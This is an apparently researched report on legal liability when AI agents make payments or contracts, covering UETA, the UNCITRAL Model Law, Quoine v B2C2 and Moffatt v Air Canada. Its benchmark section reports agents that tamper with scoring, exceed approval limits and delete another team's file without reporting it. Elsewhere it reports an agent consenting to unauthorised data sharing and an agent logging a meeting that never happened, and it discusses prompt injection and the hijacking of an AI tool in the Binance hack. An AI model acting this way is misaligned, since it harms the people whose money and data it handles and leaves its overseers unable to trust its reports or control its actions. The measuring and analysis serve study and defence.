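### The hijacked tool at Binance

An attacker who has broken into a company can also use its AI tools. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

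*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Binance's own investigation of the hack. In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on Binance's wallets. In September, they invited another engineer to a fake job interview and set an "assignment" that contained malicious code.

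Later in the attack, on October 20, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers, Ori Segal, a security executive, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal considers this the only new element, since the other steps relied on familiar methods such as reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. The case is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection or agents that make payments. But it does show that someone who takes over an employee's computer may also be able to use any AI tool the employee can use, with all of that tool's permissions.

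Binance covered the loss at first by replacing the stolen coins from its reserves. Greig reports that blockchain security experts estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen by early November. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI, thought recovering more would be very hard because about half of the stolen money had already been transferred so many times.

Few companies have reserves on Binance's scale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports on researchers who propose a standard way of compensating users when an agent loses their money. The firm supplying the agent would have to put up collateral before the agent could handle a customer's funds, and an underwriter could promise to repay losses in return for a premium. A fraudster or the recipient of a mistaken payment may well owe the user the money, so Lichtenberg's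 statement that at present "nobody has to" pay the user back is too sweeping, though it is closer to the truth about the agent's supplier, as Fowler's experience suggests. The proposal would have helped Fowler more than it would have helped the owner of Lobstar Wilde, who had set up the agent personally and had no such supplier to put up collateral.

### What current tests measure

The models behind Operator and most of those in Zscaler's test are no longer the newest. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with more recent figures. One test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat while carrying out ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far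 Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. A purchasing agent would be cheating in a similar way if it split a $30,000 order into four parts to get under a $10,000 approval limit. A high cheating score is therefore a good reason not to give a model a company card.

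The scores do not give the chance that a payment will go wrong, because each depends on the 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low score is weak evidence that an agent will avoid honest mistakes. Operator's purchase might have counted as crossing a boundary, but Lobstar Wilde was trying to send the right amount and would probably have passed.

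Gray Swan tests resistance to prompt injection separately, and the ranking changes. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test, although they had cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had an attack success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts. The prompt injection ranking is probably more useful for choosing an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and websites.

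*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, comes closer to the work of a finance department. PromptArmor attacks agents during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has breached. The attackers' aims include stealing data and manipulating company systems without permission. Zscaler's smaller test is still more direct evidence on payments because its agent could send money, but the agent had no spending limit and nobody to approve the purchase. A company with both controls would still need to know how often its staff approve a false invoice that the agent has presented as genuine.

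## The statutes on automated contracts: UETA and the UNCITRAL Model Law

Lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software long before AI agents could use a supplier's website. The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Model statutes become law only where a state enacts them. According to the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have enacted UETA, with minor variations. New York has its own law on electronic signatures instead.

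UETA is meant to give electronic records and signatures the same legal effect as paper ones. It leaves the rest of contract law alone and, according to its introductory note, "is NOT a general contracting statute". It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. A supplier that runs an ordering portal and a company that has a login for it would almost certainly meet this requirement.

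### Contracts that no person has read

UETA's term "electronic agent" covers any program used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". An AI purchasing agent easily fits this definition. The official comments class an electronic agent as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it, so despite its name it is not an agent in the legal sense.

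Under section 14 of UETA, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The drafters give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stock information falls within preset limits. The supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment, and the agreement is effective even though nobody has looked at it. Maine's *Automated transaction* provision repeats this rule word for word. Section 14 also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with an individual.

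UETA's drafters wrote that the intention a contract requires "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so a company can be bound by a contract that none of its staff intended. Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want much the same thing. With an AI agent, the developer does most of the programming and the company is only the user. The developer could, for example, make the agent favour a retailer with which it has a commercial deal. Proskauer doubts that such a conflict would shift liability from the user to the developer, but expects larger conflicts to raise harder questions.

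Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under the Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". States that enact UETA can generally apply it in place of E-SIGN. The federal rule is therefore most useful in New York, whose own statute does not mention electronic agents.

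A company therefore cannot escape a contract just because software made it. The company needs to show that the software's act was not the company's own, or that some other rule of contract law releases the company.

### Whose act it was

E-SIGN requires attribution but does not define it. TinyFish, an AI company, reports in an unsigned article that a Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left the matter to existing common law. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the official comment, a person's acts include those of their human and electronic agents. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to a machine instead of the person operating it.

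The comment lists three purchase orders that a court should attribute to a person. In one, the person types their own name on the order. In another, an employee types the person's name "pursuant to authority". In the third, the person's computer issues the order after receiving inventory information "within particular parameters". The person wanted the order in each example, so none shows what happens when an employee or a computer exceeds what the person authorized.

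For computers, this gap hardly mattered in 1999. The parameters were part of the program, which could not ignore them unless it was faulty. Today a company may write a $10,000 limit as an instruction in plain language, and its AI agent can disregard it while its login continues to work. An order above the limit falls outside the example if "parameters" means everything the company told the software, but inside it if the word means only what the software was technically able to do. The technical meaning fits the comments better, because the drafters had in mind software that could act only within its "preset programming". But they also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and accepted that courts might interpret the definition differently for such programs.

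UETA's introductory note supports both sides. It states that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a person reviewed the transaction, but it leaves other law to decide whether a record is attributable to a person. Section 9 also separates attribution from legal effect, which depends on the context and on any agreement between the parties. A court could therefore find that an acceptance was the company's act and still consider what the supplier knew.

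### The dispute over strict attribution

On the strict view, a company is responsible for whatever its software does. The comments to UETA support this with the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, since a tool has no will. The company also chooses the software and sets its permissions, while the supplier sees neither.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar result from contract law's objective standard, under which a court asks what a reasonable person would have understood from a party's words and conduct, rather than what the party privately intended. This is why someone who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it. According to TinyFish's summary of their argument, a business that deploys an AI contracting agent is not excused by its ignorance of what the agent did.

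This argument works well against a company that failed to pay attention. It is less convincing on attribution, because a court can use the objective standard to interpret conduct only once it knows whose conduct it was. A forged signature does not normally bind the person whose name was forged, even if it looks genuine. The standard can also favour the company, and probably would have done so when one of Andon Labs' vending agents agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1.

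TinyFish also mentions the view that highly uncertain bargaining between AI agents may fit tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, better than contract law. A supplier that enforces a contract can claim the price or its lost profit, while tort damages would normally cover only its actual harm, such as the cost of setting up an account. For software that costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, tort damages could be a small fraction of $180,000. A manufacturer that had already made goods to order would lose much less from a switch to tort law.

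According to TinyFish, UETA's drafters received a preliminary working-group memorandum that recommended treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". TinyFish does not say who wrote the memorandum or how the drafters responded, so its account is weak evidence of what they meant the final text to achieve. The list of defences is still useful for examining that text, because the text preserves some of them more fully than others.

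The company's strongest remaining defense is that someone hijacked the agent. The comments to section 9 of UETA allow a person to rebut attribution by proving fraud or forgery, and they mention a possible claim that a hacker intervened. Prompt injection is a harder case because the order comes from the company's own software under a valid login.

The text provides no separate defence for malfunction, but the drafters left errors by an electronic agent largely to the law of mistake. The text doesn't address unpredictable operation either, so a party would have to rely on that law or persuade a court to reinterpret the definition.

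Lack of authority is the most important defence when an agent exceeds its instructions, and UETA's text does not mention it for software. If companies could use this defence without restriction, suppliers would be worse off than they are with human buyers. A company cannot use a secret limit against a supplier who reasonably relied on an employee's apparent authority, as Edison's company found when it hired singers. Strict attribution would instead leave suppliers better off than they are with human buyers, because a company would have to honour a deal made by software that it could normally escape if an employee had made it without actual or apparent authority. It seems fairer to protect suppliers only when they had no reason to suspect a problem.

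Some acts are particularly hard to attribute because the user never considered them. TinyFish describes a study, accepted for a 2026 conference, in which researchers told an AI agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. Without asking, the agent also consented to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising, which the user had not authorised, because it wrongly concluded that this was necessary. UETA does not require it, but a court could follow the Nebraska court's approach to the nursing home papers in *Koricic* and bind the user only to the terms the task needed.

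### Whether users can undo their agents' mistakes

Some commentators believe that UETA gives users a simple way to undo an agent's mistakes. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that section 10(2) lets customers reverse such transactions if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and that the agent's provider cannot remove this right by contract. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* makes a similar claim. If they were right, sellers would bear much of the cost of agents' mistakes.

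The wording of section 10(2) does not support them. It applies to a mistake "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". It protects someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's automated website and gets no chance to correct the order. In the mugs example, the customer's own software made the error. According to the official comment, paragraph (2) "applies only to errors made by individuals". The comment calls a mistake by the electronic agent a "system error" and leaves it to other rules.

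Section 10 covers errors in transmissions between the parties to a transaction. Stern and Greenwood could reply that the shopping agent belongs to its provider, so a customer who gives it a badly worded request has erred in dealing with another person's electronic agent. But the customer must notify "the other person", who received the mistaken record, and return what that person supplied, and that person is the seller. The reply would work if the seller ran the shopping assistant itself and a customer mistyped a request to it. Such a seller has good reason to follow Stern and Greenwood's advice and add a confirmation step, because section 10(2) does not apply if the customer had an opportunity to correct the error. Stern and Greenwood are also right that a contract cannot remove the customer's right under section 10(2) where it exists.

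A company has even less chance of using section 10(2). UETA's definition of a "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, so a corporation is not an individual. If an employee mistypes an order on a supplier's automated website, the company might argue that the employee, as an individual, can cancel the order for it. The text leaves this uncertain, because section 14 expressly covers individuals acting for another person, while section 10(2) does not use those words. The argument would not arise in the $180,000 example, because nobody at the company typed anything.

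An individual who qualifies must still promptly report the error and say that they did not intend to be bound, and must take reasonable steps to return whatever they received. They must also not have used it or benefited from it. The comment warns that these conditions may be impossible to meet for information, because merely having had access to it can be a benefit. A buyer of software or data could therefore easily lose the right.

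Section 10(1) is more useful to companies. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid a mistaken record if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. The drafters meant this to cover machine errors as well as human ones. A company could agree with its supplier that the supplier will telephone a named manager before accepting any order above $10,000. If the supplier skipped the call, the company would have a good argument for cancelling the order. The supplier might answer that no error occurred in transmission because the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it, but the drafters' example of an error is a buyer who types and sends the wrong quantity, which also arrives as sent.

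Without such a procedure, the company must rely on the general law of mistake. Under the usual American test for a mistake by one party, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, the mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material adverse effect on the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (extremely unfair). A supplier could argue that a company accepts the risk of errors by putting an AI agent to work. Courts have rarely had to decide this, but *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case on trades at about 250 times the market price, examined how the law of mistake applies to conventional software.

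### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that explains each article. Like UETA, the Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

Article 1 of the Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without human review or intervention. The system may be deterministic or non-deterministic, so the definition includes AI models whose output nobody can fully predict. UETA's drafters had only guessed that such systems might be developed. Under Article 5, which resembles section 14 of UETA, a contract remains valid even if no person reviewed the actions that formed it. The same rule applies to an individual action, such as an acceptance.

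#### Attribution under article 7

The first rule in Article 7 is that if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. A company and its supplier could agree, for instance, that an order above $10,000 counts as the company's only if it carries a code from the finance department.

Where no such agreement exists, the Model Law attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The person need not have known what the system was doing. When a company uses an agent that a technology firm hosts, the person identified by these factors will usually be the company. The Model Law does not affect any claim the company may have against the firm.

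Under the third paragraph, which is much clearer than section 9 of UETA, a court may not refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, so "unpredictable operation" is not a complete defense. A company could still argue that its agent lacked authority, because according to the guide, article 7 is not meant to displace the law of agency. But UNCITRAL also regards automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, which makes it harder to apply agency law to the software.

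Attribution does not settle liability, because the fourth paragraph leaves the legal consequences to other rules, such as those on mistake. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a party intended or knew when its software acted, but left that to judges because legal systems differ so much.

#### Unexpected actions under article 8

Article 8 of the Model Law gives a company a limited defence that states may choose to enact. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The defence can defeat a whole contract or a single term. It covers programming errors and third-party interference as well as the unpredictable output of AI models, so it could apply after prompt injection.

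Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a business bears the risk of its system's output by default, but Article 8 shifts that risk to a counterparty who took advantage of an obvious error. This avoids the main faults of both strict attribution and an unrestricted defence for lack of authority, although in practice the company may struggle to prove what its counterparty should have known. Some participants in the drafting thought the article unnecessary and feared that it would interfere with national rules on mistake, but those rules continue to apply alongside it.

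The defence has a serious weakness for companies whose agents accept standard terms. It applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", so a supplier could include a waiver in those terms. The company could respond that it did not expect its agent to accept the waiver. That would work only if the supplier should have realised this, which would be difficult to show for a clause the supplier used with every customer.

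Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law solely because it used an automated system. The guide extends this to a failure to perform a binding contract, so a company bound by a contract cannot defend a claim for payment by blaming the software. California's AB 316 bars a similar defence.

#### Adoption

A company should check UNCITRAL's table of enacting states (UNCITRAL, 2026) for the state whose law governs the contract, then read that state's legislation to see whether it includes the optional article 8. UNCITRAL's earlier Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, had reached more than 90 states by 2024, so this one could also spread widely. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law on digital trade, which aims to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

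Businesses can write similar rules into their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of standard terms being prepared for this purpose at the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft. Such terms would suit regular trading partners best, since a company whose agent finds a new supplier online will often have no earlier agreement with it.

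### The $180,000 contract under both texts

Under UETA, the three-year software contract in the running example is not void for lack of human review, whether the supplier's portal confirmed it automatically or a salesperson did. Section 9 allows any kind of proof that the acceptance came from the company, so the supplier could use the portal's login records.

The company would admit that its software accepted the terms but argue that an order above $10,000 was not the company's act. It would probably lose, because it had given the agent a login that could accept terms and the supplier had no way to discover the limit. Still, UETA does not expressly decide the point. A court might instead borrow the test of apparent authority, which has begun to come up in disputes over chatbots' promises, and ask whether the supplier reasonably believed that the agent could make this deal.

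Neither part of section 10 would help the company, since it is not an individual and had not agreed on a checking procedure with the supplier. The law of mistake seems unlikely to help much either, because the supplier did not know about the limit and nothing in the example suggests an unfair price. The company would therefore probably owe the remaining $120,000. UETA does not cover whether the bank was entitled to take the first $60,000 from the company's account, because the drafters excluded the rules on payments between banks and their customers from the act.

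The Model Law leads to the same result more directly. Article 7 attributes the acceptance to the company even though nobody expected it. Article 8 would not release the company even if the state had enacted it, because a supplier that knew nothing of the limit had no reason to think the order was unexpected.

Suppose instead that the agent had told the supplier at the start that it needed approval for anything above $10,000. The supplier should then have realised that the company did not expect a $180,000 order. But the company would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected one. The supplier could point to the wide permissions and to published experiments in which AI agents exceeded their budgets, such as those by Zhu and colleagues. If that persuaded the court, article 8 would not protect the company, even though the supplier knew about the limit. Agency law would help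 the company more, if the court would apply it to software, because a supplier that knows of a limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent is free to ignore it.

The result could also change if hidden text on a website caused the agent to accept the contract. A supplier that planted the text could not enforce the deal, because it obtained the acceptance by fraud. If a stranger planted it without the supplier's knowledge, article 8 would again give the company no defence. Under UETA, the company could try to compare the stranger to a hacker, but it would have to explain why an innocent supplier should bear the loss when the company chose to let its agent read untrusted websites and accept contracts with the same login.

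## Quoine v B2C2: trades made by software at 250 times the market price

UETA leaves most errors by software to the general law of mistake, which judges developed to deal with people's errors. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court applied that law to trades made by software with no person involved. The Singapore Court of Appeal did the same on appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Both sides used programs that followed fixed rules, not AI models, and much of the courts' reasoning depends on that.

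### How the price reached 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that customers had someone to trade with. A program set Quoine's offers using prices it collected from other exchanges.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped making offers to trade ether for bitcoin. An alert should have reported the failure, but it was switched off. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining offers.

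Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange continually checked whether they could afford to buy it back at the prices then on offer. At 11:31 p.m. on April 19, with very few offers left, it calculated that Pulsar could not and automatically began buying ether for Pulsar at the best price available. The first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal market rate. Later ones cost up to 1 bitcoin. When B2C2's offers appeared at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, the exchange accepted those too. Shortly afterwards, the same thing happened with Tomita's account.

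B2C2, an English trading firm, had set that price ten months earlier. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange, and would have stopped working if it found none. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the software, had therefore built in a fallback price. It was close to infinity at first, then about 50 bitcoin, and 10 from June 2016, partly so that the exchange would not reject the order. Boonen testified that the price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

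B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought in about 12. The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine* reports a profit of $3.7 million. The trial judge counted seven trades and the Court of Appeal counted 13, but their totals are the same. The exchange did not check balances before making forced trades, so it deducted more than 3,000 bitcoin from Pulsar's account, which held 13.5.

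At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that said it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". But Quoine had posted the statement without telling customers that their contracts were changing, and both courts held that it had never become part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to challenge the trades themselves, arguing that Pulsar and Tomita had entered into them by mistake.

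### When a mistake undoes a contract

A contract normally stands even if one side made a mistake, because the other side may rely on what it was told. The main exception is when the other side knew about the mistake. In a 2005 case that the Singapore International Commercial Court discusses, a retailer's employee accidentally changed the online price of a laser printer from 3,854 Singapore dollars to 66. Before anyone corrected it, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some sued to enforce their orders and lost, because they had known the price was an error.

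Singapore has two versions of this exception. At common law, a contract is void from the start if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Wilfully ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. Under equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, a court may set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably, for example by deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake. The court first considers how careless the mistaken party was and whether setting the contract aside would harm outsiders.

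At common law, the mistake must be about a term of the contract, not just the reasons for making it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats and refused to pay because he had wanted old ones. A seller who realises that the buyer has misjudged the oats can still enforce the sale, unless he realises that the buyer thinks the contract itself promises old oats. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a shipping claim after using the wrong date in its calculation. The settlement stood even though the other side had spotted the error and said nothing.

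### Whose knowledge counts

Nobody at B2C2 or Pulsar knew about the trades until afterwards. Software has no knowledge, so a court that looked only at what people knew when the trades were made could never find that a firm had used its software to exploit a mistake. Quoine suggested imagining what the parties would have agreed face to face on a trading floor. Both courts rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting.

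Simon Thorley, the trial judge, instead asked what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended when he wrote the code. Thorley reasoned that a cook who fills a kitchen blender and switches it on knows what it is doing, but the person who switches on trading software does not decide how it will trade, because the programmer has already done so.

The Court of Appeal agreed but extended the period to the moment the contract was made, and included what "the person running the algorithm" learned in that time. Otherwise a firm could discover that its software was profiting from an error and let it run. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept 10 bitcoin, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

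They decided that he was not. Thorley had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 from losses. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and had never considered forced purchases for borrowers. Thorley called the programming opportunistic but "in no respect sinister". Boonen's email did not count because it showed only what he thought the next morning.

The majority also rejected Quoine's defence for a more basic reason. In their view, Pulsar and Tomita had made no mistake about a term, because the exchange's software was meant to buy ether at the best available price and did so. Their mistake was assuming that the exchange would work properly. Thorley had disagreed on this point, but even the dissenting appeal judge accepted that this reasoning defeated the common-law defence.

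Four of the five appeal judges upheld the contract claim, so Quoine owed damages. They rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, and Thorley had already declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply. Neither court decided whether Quoine could recover anything from Pulsar or Tomita. The loss therefore fell first on Quoine, the firm that could most easily have prevented it. Thorley listed seven failures by Quoine, including that it set no price limit on forced trades and had no clear contractual right to reverse abnormal ones. Quoine added such a right in September 2017.

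### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades in equity. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He concluded that anyone would have recognised a serious malfunction at once, as Boonen did. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing extraordinary had happened to the market. He objected that the majority's test required a programmer either to foresee the particular accident or to believe that every sale at the fallback price would be a mistake.

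Lord Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 stood to lose only a windfall. But automated traders act on their deals quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, which illustrates why the majority valued certainty. Lord Mance answered that a court applying equity can refuse to undo a deal when doing so would hurt outsiders. The problem would hardly arise in an ordinary purchase of office software, because the supplier has nothing to resell overnight.

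### Why an AI agent strains the test

Both courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes such programs as merely applying rules that somebody wrote in advance. Thorley left open how the law should treat an AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

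Nobody can read an AI model's code and predict how it would respond to a new supplier's offer, even when the developer has turned off most of the randomness in how the model chooses its words. With the randomness on, as it usually is, an AI agent given the same task twice may buy different things. Boonen could explain to a court why he typed in the number 10, but nobody types in the price that an AI agent accepts. The developer trained a general-purpose model and has probably never heard of the supplier, and the company wrote a few lines of instructions, so a court would learn very little by asking either of them what they meant by the price.

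Fu points out in *Algorithmic Contracts* that every step in forming a contract traditionally involves human thought. When software follows fixed rules, a court can at least examine the thinking that went into them, but it needs something else to examine when the software is an AI agent.

One candidate is the user's knowledge, which the Court of Appeal allowed for when it referred to the person running the algorithm. This would catch a supplier that told its AI sales agent to accept any price, however absurd, in the hope that buyers would make mistakes. But most users give no such instruction and do not watch each deal. If only their knowledge counted, a business could protect itself by not monitoring its deals. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the Court of Appeal quotes, warned that a similar approach would exempt anyone who trades through software from this part of the law.

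A court could instead treat the company as knowing what its software had registered. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Lauren Scholz to treat algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them, without making them legal persons. If a supplier's AI sales agent logged that a buyer had probably added a zero by mistake, the supplier might then count as knowing it. But such records can be false, as when Anthropic's shopkeeping agent noted a meeting that never took place.

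Oliver, whom Gilbert + Tobin also cites, would avoid the question by treating anyone who sets up an AI to make contracts as openly offering to deal on whatever terms the AI proposes. That rule is simple, but without some limit it would let the AI commit that person to anything.

Lord Mance's test sets a limit based on what a reasonable counterparty would have noticed, and article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law sets a similar one. Gilbert + Tobin objects that reasonableness is an uncertain standard for a "black box" from which people should expect the unexpected. This is a good objection to a test of what the company could have expected from its agent. It is weaker against a test of what the supplier should have noticed, because a salesperson can recognise a price ten times the usual one without knowing how the buyer's software works. Lord Mance's test will be harder to apply to custom work that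 has no usual price, but it still seems better suited to AI agents than a search for the programmer's intentions.

### $600,000 for a $60,000 product

Suppose the agent in the running example agrees to pay $600,000 a year for software that normally costs $60,000, and a salesperson at the supplier notices the difference. Over three years, the company would owe $1.8 million instead of $180,000. The bank credential's $250,000 daily limit would block the first year's payment if the agent tried to send it all at once, so the company might well find out before any money left.

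A court would have to decide what kind of mistake the company had made, but it would not have to consider what any programmer knew, because a person at the supplier knew. If the agent meant to offer $60,000 and added a zero, the situation resembles the printers case, and the contract would be void under Singapore law. It would also be void if the salesperson only suspected the error and chose not to check. If the agent had wrongly judged the software to be worth $600,000, the situation is closer to the oats case, and the company might have to pay even though the salesperson knew it was a terrible deal.

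The supplier could also follow the majority in *Quoine* and argue that nobody at the company had any belief about this particular price. They believed only that the agent would stay within its $10,000 limit, which looks like an assumption about how a system would work. The company's best reply is that Quoine's exchange worked as designed, while the agent did not follow its instructions. For that reply to succeed, the court would have to look to the company's instructions, not the agent's output, to decide what the company meant to offer.

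American law may be more favourable to the company, because the test that Stern and Greenwood summarise covers mistaken assumptions and does not require that the supplier actually knew of the mistake. Even if a court applied apparent authority to software, that doctrine would not help a supplier that had noticed the absurd price.

The company's position is weaker if the supplier's own ordering system accepted the $600,000 and nobody saw it until the next morning. The majority in *Quoine* would ask why somebody had programmed the system to accept such a price. A programmer who writes a rule accepting any bid at or above the list price may be careless without planning to profit from buyers' errors, and what the staff realised the next day would come too late to help the company. Under Lord Mance's approach, the company could probably escape the contract, provided it acted before the supplier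 spent money on the order or made commitments to others because of it.

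## Air Canada and later cases: promises made by chatbots

The best-known case about a company's chatbot involves Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The customer bought tickets because of it. The case is simpler than *Quoine*, in which software made contracts that nobody at either firm had seen, because Air Canada's chatbot made no contract.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

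Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the reply, according to which someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada gave no reduction after the trip.

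Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the lower fare on November 17. Air Canada refused to pay. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link it had provided.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized this in his own words as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since a business is normally responsible for what its customer service staff tell customers.

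Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the misleading answer and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other. Air Canada also mentioned terms in its tariff but never produced them, so it could not prove a defence based on the contract.

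The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages seem to be C$20 too low because the decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims quickly and informally. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions. Within a week, the law academic Hedley (2024) described it in a post to a legal mailing list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have been repeating prewritten text.

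Rivers also did not hold that Air Canada had agreed to sell cheaper tickets. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement, while contract damages are meant to put them where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The difference hardly mattered to Moffatt, because Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights. It could matter much more to a supplier. If an AI purchasing agent wrongly tells a supplier that a manager has approved a $180,000 order, and the supplier spends $3,000 setting up accounts before learning the truth, a claim like Moffatt's would normally recover only the $3,000.

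English law probably allows similar claims. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, covered harm caused by AI in July 2026. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the statement discusses negligent misrepresentation as a possible claim over a chatbot's false statements. According to *AI liability clarified*, the Taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. The business that used the chatbot may therefore have no one to pass the loss on to. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier ones.

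### The German and Chinese rulings

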